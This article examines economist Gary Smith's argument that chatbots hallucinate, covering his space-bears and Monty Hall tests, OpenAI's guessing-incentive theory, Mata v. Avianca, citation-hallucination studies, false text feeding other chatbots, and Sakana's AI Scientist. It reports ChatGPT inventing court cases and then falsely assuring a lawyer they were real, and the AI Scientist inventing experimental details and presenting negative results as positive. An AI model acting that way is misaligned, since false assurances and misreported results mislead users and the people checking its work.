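# Gary Smith on chatbot hallucinations, fabricated citations and polluted information

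## Why Smith thinks chatbots invent facts: the argument of early 2023

Gary Smith is an American economist and emeritus professor at Pomona College in California who argues that chatbots state falsehoods and invent references because they do not know how words relate to the world. He came to the subject from statistics. Much of his research re-examines published findings that look too good, such as a claim that famous people can postpone death until after their birthdays. Smith and a student, Heather Royer, re-examined the 26 people in the data who had died in their birth month and counted 13 deaths before the birthday, one on the day and 12 after it. *The AI Delusion* (2018) applied the same suspicion to computers that search data for patterns. Smith (2024) later called the book "deeply skeptical of the claims made for AI". The philosopher Edward Feser, in a review excerpted in Mind Matters'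 *If Computers Are Intelligent, Climbing a Tree Is Flying* (2019), took its message to be that the real danger is AI staying dumber than people. Smith's later book *Distrust* (2023) covers the misuse of data in science. He also writes a column for Mind Matters, an online magazine of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where he is a senior fellow. The center professes a belief in "human exceptionalism", but Smith's arguments rest on statistics and do not depend on that belief.

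### How a chatbot produces an answer

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict likely next words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. The model will almost always continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", because a great many documents do. The basic procedure does not involve looking anything up.

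Engineers call this first pass over text pretraining. In post-training, which comes next, people correct and rate the model's answers, and developers use that feedback to shape how it replies. Many chatbots now add retrieval, in which software looks up documents when a user asks a question, often by web search, and feeds them to the model. A hallucination is a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, stresses that hallucinations involve no intent to deceive, and that retrieval makes them less common but does not eliminate them.

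### Forty-nine bears

In February 2023 Smith reported a short conversation with ChatGPT in Mind Matters' *Let's Take the "I" Out of AI*. He asked how many bears Russians had sent into space. ChatGPT answered about 49 since 1957, which Microsoft's chatbot Copilot later repeated. When Smith asked for their names, it gave seven: Alyosha, Ugolek, Zvezdochka, Strelka, Belka, Pushinka and Vladimir. When he asked for a reference, it gave a link to a National Geographic article on all the bears. Russia has sent no bears into space, and the article does not exist.

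The names in ChatGPT's answer belong to real dogs. Belka and Strelka orbited the Earth in August 1960, Zvezdochka and Ugolek were also Soviet space dogs, and Pushinka was one of Strelka's puppies. Laika flew in 1957, a year that also appears in the answer. ChatGPT had attached real associations from the Soviet space program to the animal in Smith's question, and it did not correct the question's false premise.

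The link shows the same process producing a reference. It had the parts of a real address in the usual order: the magazine's web domain, a folder for animals, a year and a month, then a string of hyphenated words about bears, space and the Soviet Union. Many real addresses follow this pattern, so a model can learn it very well, with each part making the next one likely. The prediction doesn't depend on whether a page exists at the finished address, so a fabricated citation can look as tidy as a real one.

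### Smith's argument and its root in data mining

Smith's explanation has four steps:

1. A language model learns statistical patterns in text.
2. It does not know what the words mean or how they relate to the real world.
3. It therefore cannot tell true statements from false ones.
4. Its errors are therefore built into the system, and are not glitches that someone can easily fix.

Smith tested the claim about meaning with the Monty Hall problem, in which a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door and offers the contestant a switch. With three doors, ChatGPT correctly answered that switching wins two times in three. Smith then increased the number of doors to ten. The contestant's first choice is wrong nine times in ten, and the prize is then behind one of the eight other doors still closed, so switching wins 9/10 × 1/8, or 11.25% of the time. In three attempts, ChatGPT answered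 12.5%, 71.1% and 87.5%, and in the first it treated 1/8 as smaller than 1/10.

That is decent evidence that the ChatGPT of early 2023 had matched a familiar text without working out the problem. But Smith added that human trainers might have corrected the answers by the time anyone read his column, and that this would not fix the models' failure to grasp meaning. His reasoning lets him count wrong answers as evidence for his view while discounting any right ones.

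Smith's suspicion of patterns long predates ChatGPT. He uses "data mining" to mean searching data for statistical patterns without first having a theory to test, and he restated its link to chatbots in January 2026, in Mind Matters' *The Core Problem with Large Language Models*. One of his examples is a study that found a correlation between Google searches for the word "debt" and the Dow Jones stock index. Over the study's seven years of data, trading on the pattern returned 23.0% a year, against 2.2% for holding the stocks. Over the next seven years, it returned 2.81% a year, against 8.60%. Smith argues that larger data sets contain more such coincidences while the number of useful relationships stays limited, so any one pattern is less likely to be useful. In his view, language models do the same kind of data mining with words instead of numbers.

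The comparison is about half right. The debt pattern failed because it was a coincidence, and coincidences do not carry over to new data, but much of what a language model learns does. OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), notes that errors in spelling and parentheses disappear as models grow, the opposite of what Smith's paradox would suggest. The errors that persist concern facts that follow no pattern, such as a pet's birthday. The model cannot infer the date from other data, but it produces one anyway.

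Smith's 2023 column also contained a concession. ChatGPT was "undeniably getting better at giving factually correct answers", he wrote, thanks to human fine-tuning and to users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He denied only that this amounted to computers improving on their own. By 2026 he had three reasons why training by experts is still no cure:

- Experts cannot anticipate every prompt.
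- Many real decisions involve subjective probabilities, which a system without understanding cannot reliably generate and trainers cannot work out in advance.
- Following instructions is not general intelligence.

The point about unforeseen prompts is a strong objection to having trainers correct answers one at a time. It is a weaker objection to training a model to say it does not know instead of guessing, because that habit could extend to questions no trainer thought of. The remark about general intelligence is irrelevant for a reason Smith gave in his own 2023 column, where he called the debate over defining intelligence a distraction and asked instead whether computers are competent at specific tasks. The remaining claim is about probabilities, which researchers can measure.

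### The rival explanation: guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known alternative to Smith's account. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI and the fourth at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They explain separately why hallucinations arise in pretraining and why they survive post-training.

For pretraining, suppose that the training text contains no errors at all. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones (V) and errors (E), and set a quiz in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors. Any language model can take the quiz: count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

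model's error rate ≥ 2 × (its error rate on the quiz) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The remaining term comes from the quiz, and nobody can tell true birthdays from false ones without having seen them. A model that fits its training text closely will therefore generate false birthdays.

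"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also estimates how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. A model is unlikely to get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many documents mention it.

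Post-training ought to remove these errors, but it removes only some. On this account, the rest survive because of how developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a one in four chance of guessing each of the other 40. It would average 70 points if it guessed and get 60 if it abstained. If each error lost a point, guessing would average only 40 points, while abstaining would still get 60. With a penalty of L points per error, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 90% for a penalty of nine. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

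OpenAI published a real case from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column applies the one-point penalty to the company's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Even the more careful model scores below zero, the score it would have received by abstaining on every question. Current models still differ widely in how often they guess.

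Smith wrote that language models are not trained to distinguish true statements from false ones, and OpenAI agrees that pretraining text carries no true/false labels. They disagree when Smith goes on to say that models cannot make the distinction. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the research, includes an experiment directly relevant to that claim. The researchers had four leading models answer each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The reported scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. Errors fell for the other three models as well. A model can repeat a popular mistake, so two matching answers are not guaranteed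 to be true. Still, if a system had "no way of knowing" true from false, as Smith put it in 2026, it should not be able to discard two-thirds of its errors while keeping most of its correct answers.

The evidence on probabilities is mixed. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions, which matched its success rate closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers told the four models how errors would count, with scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points. All four were so overconfident that they scored below zero without the consistency check. Smith is right to distrust the confidence of finished chatbots, but the GPT-4 chart suggests that a model can acquire a sense of probability in pretraining and that later training can damage it.

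Some parts of the theory are compatible with Smith's argument. The theory does not easily explain invented references. Authors publicize their work, so most publications should appear in the training text more than once, yet models have often fabricated references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply a less reliable store of titles than a database, which is not far from what Smith would say. The mathematics also does not address his claim about meaning. *Innovation* (2026) observes that the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, on which the proof builds, has no semantic notion of truth. In that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

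The sharpest disagreement is over whether anyone can fix the problem. Shao sides with Smith and expects hallucinations to persist as long as models work by predicting the next word. Kalai and colleagues answer that producing one word at a time matters no more in a model than in a human speaker, and that hallucinations are inevitable only for models fresh from pretraining. OpenAI sells chatbots and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The proof's validity does not depend on who wrote it, but better scoring can change the products only if developers adopt it.

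### Whether unreliability follows from a lack of understanding

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit had attacked the claim about meaning before ChatGPT existed. He was arguing against Michael Egnor, another Mind Matters writer, who held that every thought is about something while computation has no meaning in itself. Egnor (2020) quotes Shallit's reply. Shallit pointed out that the mathematics program Maple returns π²/6 when asked to sum the infinite series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, and asked who could reasonably deny that this answer has meaning. Egnor could respond that the meaning belongs to the person reading the screen, so the example does not settle the dispute.

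The Maple example matters more to Smith's argument than the dispute does, because Maple's answer is correct whether or not Maple understands series. Smith himself says he uses computers almost daily for calculations, calls this work "error-free", and denies that it is intelligence. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, although it understands nothing. Students bluff on exams even though they understand the words in the questions.

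Smith's conclusion therefore depends on more than a chatbot's lack of understanding. The chatbot must also take on open-ended questions and answer them whether or not it has any basis for an answer, which fairly describes ChatGPT in February 2023. Smith could reasonably reply that calculators and databases are reliable because people who understood the subject limited the questions in advance, and nobody can do that for everything a chatbot's users may ask. But if that is the problem, abstention, retrieval and checks on the model's own answers can each reduce it. Researchers have to measure by how much, because they cannot work it out from a premise about meaning.

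## Invented court cases and academic references, 2023 to 2026

Two months after his column about bears, Smith wrote about false statements that hurt real people. *Our misplaced faith in AI is turning the internet into a cesspool* (Salon, 2023), written with Jeffrey Funk, a retired professor, describes two that ChatGPT made. It told voters in an Australian town that their mayor had gone to prison for bribery, when the mayor had helped to expose a bribery scandal. It also accused a law professor, supposedly at Georgetown University, of sexually harassing a student during a class trip to Alaska, and cited a Washington Post story. According to Smith and Funk, the professor had never taught at Georgetown or taken students on a trip, nobody had made such an accusation, and the Post had published no such story. They took the errors as evidence that people trust chatbots far too much.

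Their next example is Tyler Cowen, a respected economist and professor at George Mason University. In early 2023, he wrote on his blog that Francis Bacon, the English pioneer of science, had been a critic of the printing press. According to Smith and Funk's Mind Matters article *A Sloppy “AI Scientist” Could Make the Science Crisis Much Worse*, ChatGPT had generated the claim, along with bogus references and quotations. They compare chatbots with SCIgen, a prank program that strung random words into computer-science papers. Researchers later found 243 published papers written wholly or partly with SCIgen. Smith and Funk argue that if reviewers let those papers through, they may well miss errors in a language model's far more persuasive prose.

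Air Canada's customer-service chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline lost the resulting lawsuit, which Shao cites as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The case involved no invented reference, but in his January 2026 column for Mind Matters, Smith lists it beside the New York lawyers who filed invented cases. He attributes both to the same "core problem", the models' lack of understanding.

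### Mata v. Avianca

The New York case is the best documented of Smith's examples, because Judge P. Kevin Castel recounted the events in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that sets a two-year limit for suing. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused that limit.

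Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced for about 30 years, but only in state courts. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. ChatGPT's reply supported that position in general terms but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, for specific holdings in federal cases, and for more cases. As Castel put it, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Each request presupposed that suitable cases existed, much as Smith's question had presupposed that Russia sent bears into space.

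Six of the decisions did not exist: Varghese, Miller, Petersen, Shaboon, Martinez and Durden. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca checked the brief for style, signed it and filed it on March 1. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, but nobody withdrew the brief. In April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, and on April 25 the two lawyers filed what they presented as copies or excerpts. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with an arrow from its interface still visible.

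The invented opinions looked like real ones, but their contents were false and inconsistent. Varghese listed real judges and gave a docket number and a page reference to a series of law reports, but both belonged to other cases. It began as a suit over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Varghese also relied on other decisions that did not exist, and Petersen cited itself as a precedent.

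At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and asked whether the other cases were fake. It replied that they were all real and that he could find them in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In his May affidavit, he implied that this answer had misled him before at least one of the filings. In June he declared that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions on May 4, when he already suspected the cases were fake. Castel called these explanations "shifting and contradictory".

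Willison attributed ChatGPT's reply to its training data. People who are asked whether they are sure often say they have double-checked, so a model trained on their conversations produces the same answer without checking anything. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to confirm an answer it had already given, whereas the consistency check that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested compares two separate answers to a question.

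On June 22, 2023, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to send letters to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted the truth in March or April. They first did so on May 25. Before at least one of the two filings, Schwartz had searched for Varghese and failed to find it. The case supports Smith's account of what ChatGPT does, but Castel punished the lawyers for their own bad faith.

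### How many filings, and how courts respond

Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" other lawyers, but called that assumption naive in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had begun collecting such decisions from around the world. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fakes that nobody noticed.

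Charlotin's total rose from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025). It had reached 1,352 by April 2026. By late November it was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). A separate British count by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

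The flow of new cases seems to be slowing. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. He mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered". Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The quarterly figures leave 944 cases from before 2026, but his database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, so he seems to have added many late. Meanwhile, lawyers' use of AI has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If cases are really falling while use grows, Smith's claim that there is no simple fix looks too pessimistic for this kind of error.

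Judges still respond mainly by punishing individuals, sometimes more severely than Castel did. One federal judge barred a California attorney from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Professional training does not guarantee that lawyers will avoid false citations. In November 2026, the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quoted a Guardian report about a senior British crown prosecutor who had cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search.

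Some errors are harder to spot because the cited cases exist. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing were false. In his correction, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

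### How often models invent references

These cases prove that chatbots invent references and that people suffer for it. They cannot show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many sound references chatbots supplied over the same period. Smith denies that his hundreds of examples are mere "gotchas" and presents them as demonstrations that language models are inherently unreliable. One failure is enough to refute the claim that a chatbot never fails, but Smith selected his examples because they were failures, so they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. Estimating the rate requires a fixed set of requests or a systematic audit. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), for example, audited 111 million references in scientific papers.

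Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, ran an early test of the first kind. They wrote three prompts for each of the Journal of Economic Literature's research categories, all asking for published sources. The first prompt asked for a summary of the category, the second covered a well-known topic within it, and the third covered a narrower topic, such as how the supply of electric vehicles has changed the car industry. Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* (2023) gives examples.

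The researchers gave these prompts to GPT-3.5 and later to GPT-4. In *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations*, Buchanan expected a quick solution because the errors are so easy to catch. In April 2025 her team tried the same prompts on GPT-4o with web search, which she describes in *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* on Economist Writing Every Day.

Two other studies show how much the topic matters. In one, published in JMIR Mental Health, researchers had GPT-4o write about three psychiatric disorders. Petrova (2025) reported on it for the news site PsyPost in *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*. In the other, *How generative artificial intelligence portrays science*, Volk, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) simulated interviews with ChatGPT about science.

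| Test | Model | Request | References that did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Economics, all prompts | Over 30% |
| Buchanan | GPT-4 | Economics, all prompts | Over 20% |
| Buchanan | GPT-4 | Economics, narrowest prompts | 43% |
| Economist Writing Every Day | GPT-4o with web search | Economics, same prompts | At least a third |
| PsyPost | GPT-4o | Binge eating disorder, general overview | 17% |
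| PsyPost | GPT-4o | Binge eating disorder, specialized review | 46% |
| Volk and colleagues, as reported by Shao | ChatGPT | Science with broad consensus | 0.6% |

The 0.6% figure, which Shao calls "episodic evidence", comes from a study by Volk and colleagues of how ChatGPT portrays science. Still, they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same models that invented more than a fifth of their references in economics. The rates probably differ because the main papers on a settled subject appear in many documents, as Einstein's birthday does. There are fewer such papers on a narrow question, but the user still wants a list.

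Insisting on references can therefore backfire. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems made unsupported claims more often. The sample is small, but the result fits Schwartz's experience with ChatGPT, which cited no cases until he demanded some.

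Web search should help, since the model can copy a real record instead of recalling one, but only if the software finds the right record and the model copies it correctly. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, thinks most modern systems now use search, and he no longer sees invented references as a serious issue at his own institution. In the 2025 economics test, however, GPT-4o drew on sites such as Investopedia even though the prompt asked for published papers.

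Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested this with newer models. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and author names for 931 real papers, turned on web search and asked for complete references. The models fabricated 1.8% of the details, such as dates and page numbers, and left out 10.1%. Only 50.9% of the references were correct in every detail. These rates are not comparable with those in economics, where the models had to choose the papers themselves. For that harder task, Rao and Callison-Burch cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who found hallucination rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models tested without search.

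The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, although they searched for nearly all of the recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that models still rely heavily on memory; search services may also be slow to index new papers. On recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of details right and Claude 54.7%.

Rao and Callison-Burch trace the errors to "the generative process itself", which is close to Smith's view. But they also raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% by having ordinary software fetch the official record and the model revise its reference to match. Errors that come from how a model generates text can therefore become much rarer when the model has less to generate.

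### Whether users are to blame

A critic on Twitter complained that Buchanan's team had tested only GPT-4o for its 2025 result, a model the critic considered bad and almost never used. Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* predicts that more people will blame users for not picking a better model, not writing a better prompt, or giving a chatbot the task at all.

The point about models is fair, and the decline in court cases supports it. The advice on prompts is weaker, because Buchanan's team explicitly asked for published papers with author, year and journal and still got invented references. On the task, the post describes language models as "telling you what literature ought to exist as opposed to what does exist". Anyone who defends chatbots this way has largely accepted Smith's warning against relying on them for facts.

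Users who file documents in court have a duty to check them. Neumeister (2023) reported in *Lawyers tell angry New York judge that A.I. tricked them* that Schwartz's firm pleaded "carelessness, not bad faith". Castel rejected that defense. But a duty to check does not make the tool reliable, and warnings do little to help. ChatGPT's page already carried one in 2023, and Willison replied that "users don’t read anything". People representing themselves often cannot get a lawyer to check their filings. Air Canada's customer had asked the airline's own chatbot about its fares, and the Australian mayor and the law professor did not have to use ChatGPT to become the subjects of its false claims.

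Software can do part of the checking. Hicks's organization, Free Law Project, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which GPT-5 searched legal databases and the web and caught every nonexistent citation. It missed about one in six citation errors overall, including some misquotations and misdescribed rulings. Someone still has to read the decision to catch those.

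## The prediction that false text will spread and feed on itself

In the April 2023 Salon article that described the false stories about the mayor and the law professor, Smith and Funk also predicted that in "the very near future", "most things (maybe nearly everything) on the internet will ...". They expected much of it to be deliberate. Even if the big companies restrained their chatbots, spammers and fraudsters could build their own. A Stanford team had just made what the two writers considered a ChatGPT-level model for $600, and another group soon did it for $300. Smith and Funk thought sane people would leave social media unless the platforms shut down the bots. For other parts of the internet, they suggested a paywall, with humans vetting the content behind it for accuracy and usefulness.

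This forecast is hard to score because Smith and Funk gave no date and did not define "garbage". Some of what they complained about is also older than chatbots. For example, they cite a 2019 poll in which 20% of British adults thought the Moon landings were probably or definitely faked. Counting machine-written pages would not settle whether the forecast was right, because such pages can be accurate. Smith's narrower claim, that models take in false model output and repeat it, is easier to examine.

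### The return of the bears

In *Internet Pollution*, published in Mind Matters in January 2024, Smith argued that as false model output fills the web, developers will train later models on it, and those models will repeat it. He added that the models cannot screen it out, for the reason he gave in 2023, and that they "can generate falsehoods faster than humans can correct them".

Smith's evidence came from repeating his question about Russian bears in space. When ChatGPT first came up with 49 bears, Smith reported, no web page mentioned that number or the bears' names. By the time he asked Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, several pages discussed ChatGPT's mistake. Copilot gave the figure of 49 in the same words and listed the same seven names in the same order. It added that these "brave bears" had served in the Soviet space program of the 1960s. Three of its four references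 discussed ChatGPT's false claims about bears, and the fourth was a history of Russian space dogs. Two of the three were by Smith or quoted him, but neither link led to his report of the 49-bears exchange.

Copilot may have searched the web, found the false answer on a page that ridiculed it, and repeated the answer without the ridicule. This kind of loop can start as soon as someone publishes a page, without any training on polluted text. But Copilot did not link to Smith's report, so this explanation assumes that it copied from a page it did not cite.

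Smith's own prediction was about training, so it explains the answer only if GPT-4 was trained on pages about the bears. OpenAI trained the first version of GPT-4 mostly on text from before September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release, but trained later versions on newer text. It is unclear from Smith's test which version he used.

Copilot may not have copied the answer at all. OpenAI built both models, probably from much of the same text, so GPT-4 may have made the same error of replacing Soviet dogs with bears. But in other conversations ChatGPT had told Smith that there were 5 bears, or 52. It would be quite a coincidence for Copilot to arrive independently at the same number, wording and seven names. Copying through search therefore seems the most likely explanation, but one answer cannot prove it. Someone with access to the model could have tested this by asking the question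 many times, with search on and off, and comparing how often the 49 bears appeared.

A case from September 2023 is easier to trace because the false claim, the page that carried it and the chatbots that repeated it are all known. Daniel Griffin, an information science researcher, had posted two examples of chatbots making false statements about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, with a disclaimer that the statements were untrue. Sims reports in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI* that Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard then used Griffin's posts as a source and attributed to Shannon a paper he never wrote. Microsoft corrected the error and suggested that such mistakes are more likely on subjects that people have written little about.

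A loop can also start with a joke written by a person. In March 2023, Willison (2023) described how Bard used a joke in an online forum as the source for an answer that Google had shut Bard down. A tweet included that answer, a news article covered the tweet, and Bing then cited the article in its own answer that Bard had been shut down.

Griffin's case and Willison's both involve search, so they show that false text can circulate between chatbots within months or even days, but not that it makes the next generation of models worse.

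### When models learn from models

Researchers call the strongest version of that worry "model collapse", a loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. It differs from Smith's loop, in which particular falsehoods multiply. Model collapse can happen even if no sentence is false, because each model learns from a limited sample and rare things disappear.

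Suppose that 1% of human documents mention a certain fact. A model learns this rate perfectly and writes 100 documents, and developers train the next model on those alone. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the second model nor any later one can learn the fact. With 100 such facts, about 37 would vanish in the first round, and more would vanish in each later round. A fact that appears in half of all documents would almost certainly survive.

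Yin and colleagues, who audited references in scientific papers, cite the best-known experiments on this. Shumailov and colleagues published them in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated over the generations, but much less when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that this deterioration, known as model collapse, depends on throwing the human text away. In their experiments, models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when the researchers added it to that data. The arithmetic above explains this result, because the obscure fact stays in the training set as long as the original documents do.

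Human text also limits Smith's loop. Suppose that a share *h* of human text is false, that a model repeats the false share of its training text and adds a further share *e* of its own errors, and that a share *m* of each new training set comes from the previous model. The false share of the training text then settles at

h + e × m/(1 − m)

If 1% of human text is false and each model adds two percentage points to the false share of the text it learns from, the false share of all text settles at 3% when half of the text is machine-written and at 19% when nine-tenths is. The share keeps climbing, by two points a round, only when all of the text is machine-written. This toy calculation assumes that developers filter nothing and that models repeat errors in proportion to how often they appear. But it suggests that Smith's worry is most justified for obscure subjects, where machines may supply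 nearly all the text even if people write most of the web. For example, hardly anyone wrote about Russian space bears before ChatGPT invented them. Microsoft's explanation of the Shannon case also supports this conclusion.

Models as a whole have not deteriorated so far. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) had successive models write machine-learning papers, and the newer the model, the better its papers scored. An automated reviewer scored the papers, so this is not a direct test of whether false text feeds on itself. Still, Smith predicted that models would become "increasingly prone" to repeating falsehoods, and such a general decline should have been visible by 2026.

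### The "AI Scientist"

Smith and Funk had already criticized the system that wrote those papers. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced the AI Scientist in August 2024 as a program that thinks of a research idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper for less than $15. In Mind Matters, Smith and Funk said they had first thought the announcement was a prank and had written to one of the researchers to check. They asked why anyone would advertise the price, since doing so seemed to invite paper mills, which sell bogus research papers, to use the software.

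Smith and Funk had three main objections. The claim that the papers were good enough for a top conference came from Sakana's own automated reviewer. The developers admitted that the system sometimes invented experimental details and presented negative results as positive. And Smith and Funk thought the system was designed to get papers through peer review, when society needs research that improves lives.

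*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025) largely confirmed the complaint about sloppy work. Five of twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors, and several manuscripts contained invented numerical results. The evaluators still considered the system a significant advance in automating research.

With the organizers' permission, Lu and colleagues then submitted three papers by an improved version to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The human reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Nobody had edited the papers, though the researchers had picked the most promising outputs at each stage.

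This answers the objection about self-assessment, but only weakly. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Their figures also support Smith and Funk's distrust of the automated reviewer. The automated reviewer was about as accurate as human reviewers overall, but it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. In an experiment at another conference, the corresponding figure for human reviewers was 17%.

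The system still produced inaccurate citations. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the accepted paper cost about $140 and took 15 hours. Jeff Clune, one of the system's creators, called the papers "okay but not great" and expected "a lot of slop and garbage" in the short term, which is close to Smith and Funk's forecast. Clune also expects AI eventually to do far better science than people, which Smith and Funk would dispute. Sakana AI says it watermarks every paper it generates and recommends that others do the same, but a paper mill has no reason to comply.

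The system's successor has more checks and gives people a larger role. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that links each claim in a manuscript to its source and uses a separate AI agent to look for numbers and conclusions that the results do not support. Researchers used a development version to help produce a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted after limited human editing and verification. Working alone, the system also developed an optimization method, now in a public software library, that equaled or beat a standard one on five of seven new control tasks. The complaint that such systems produce only papers is therefore out of date. The complaint that they are unreliable is better supported, since Lange and colleagues added the checks partly because earlier versions could validate experiments poorly.

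### Fabricated references in the published literature

The earliest evidence of machine-written papers came from careless authors. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* reports a search for two stock phrases from ChatGPT's replies, one of them "as of my last knowledge update". The search found 139 papers with apparently undisclosed use of a chatbot, 19 of them in indexed journals. Many had already spread, with the 20 papers on health appearing at 46 web addresses. But the search could find only papers whose authors had failed to delete the phrases, so it doesn't measure the overall rate of undisclosed use.

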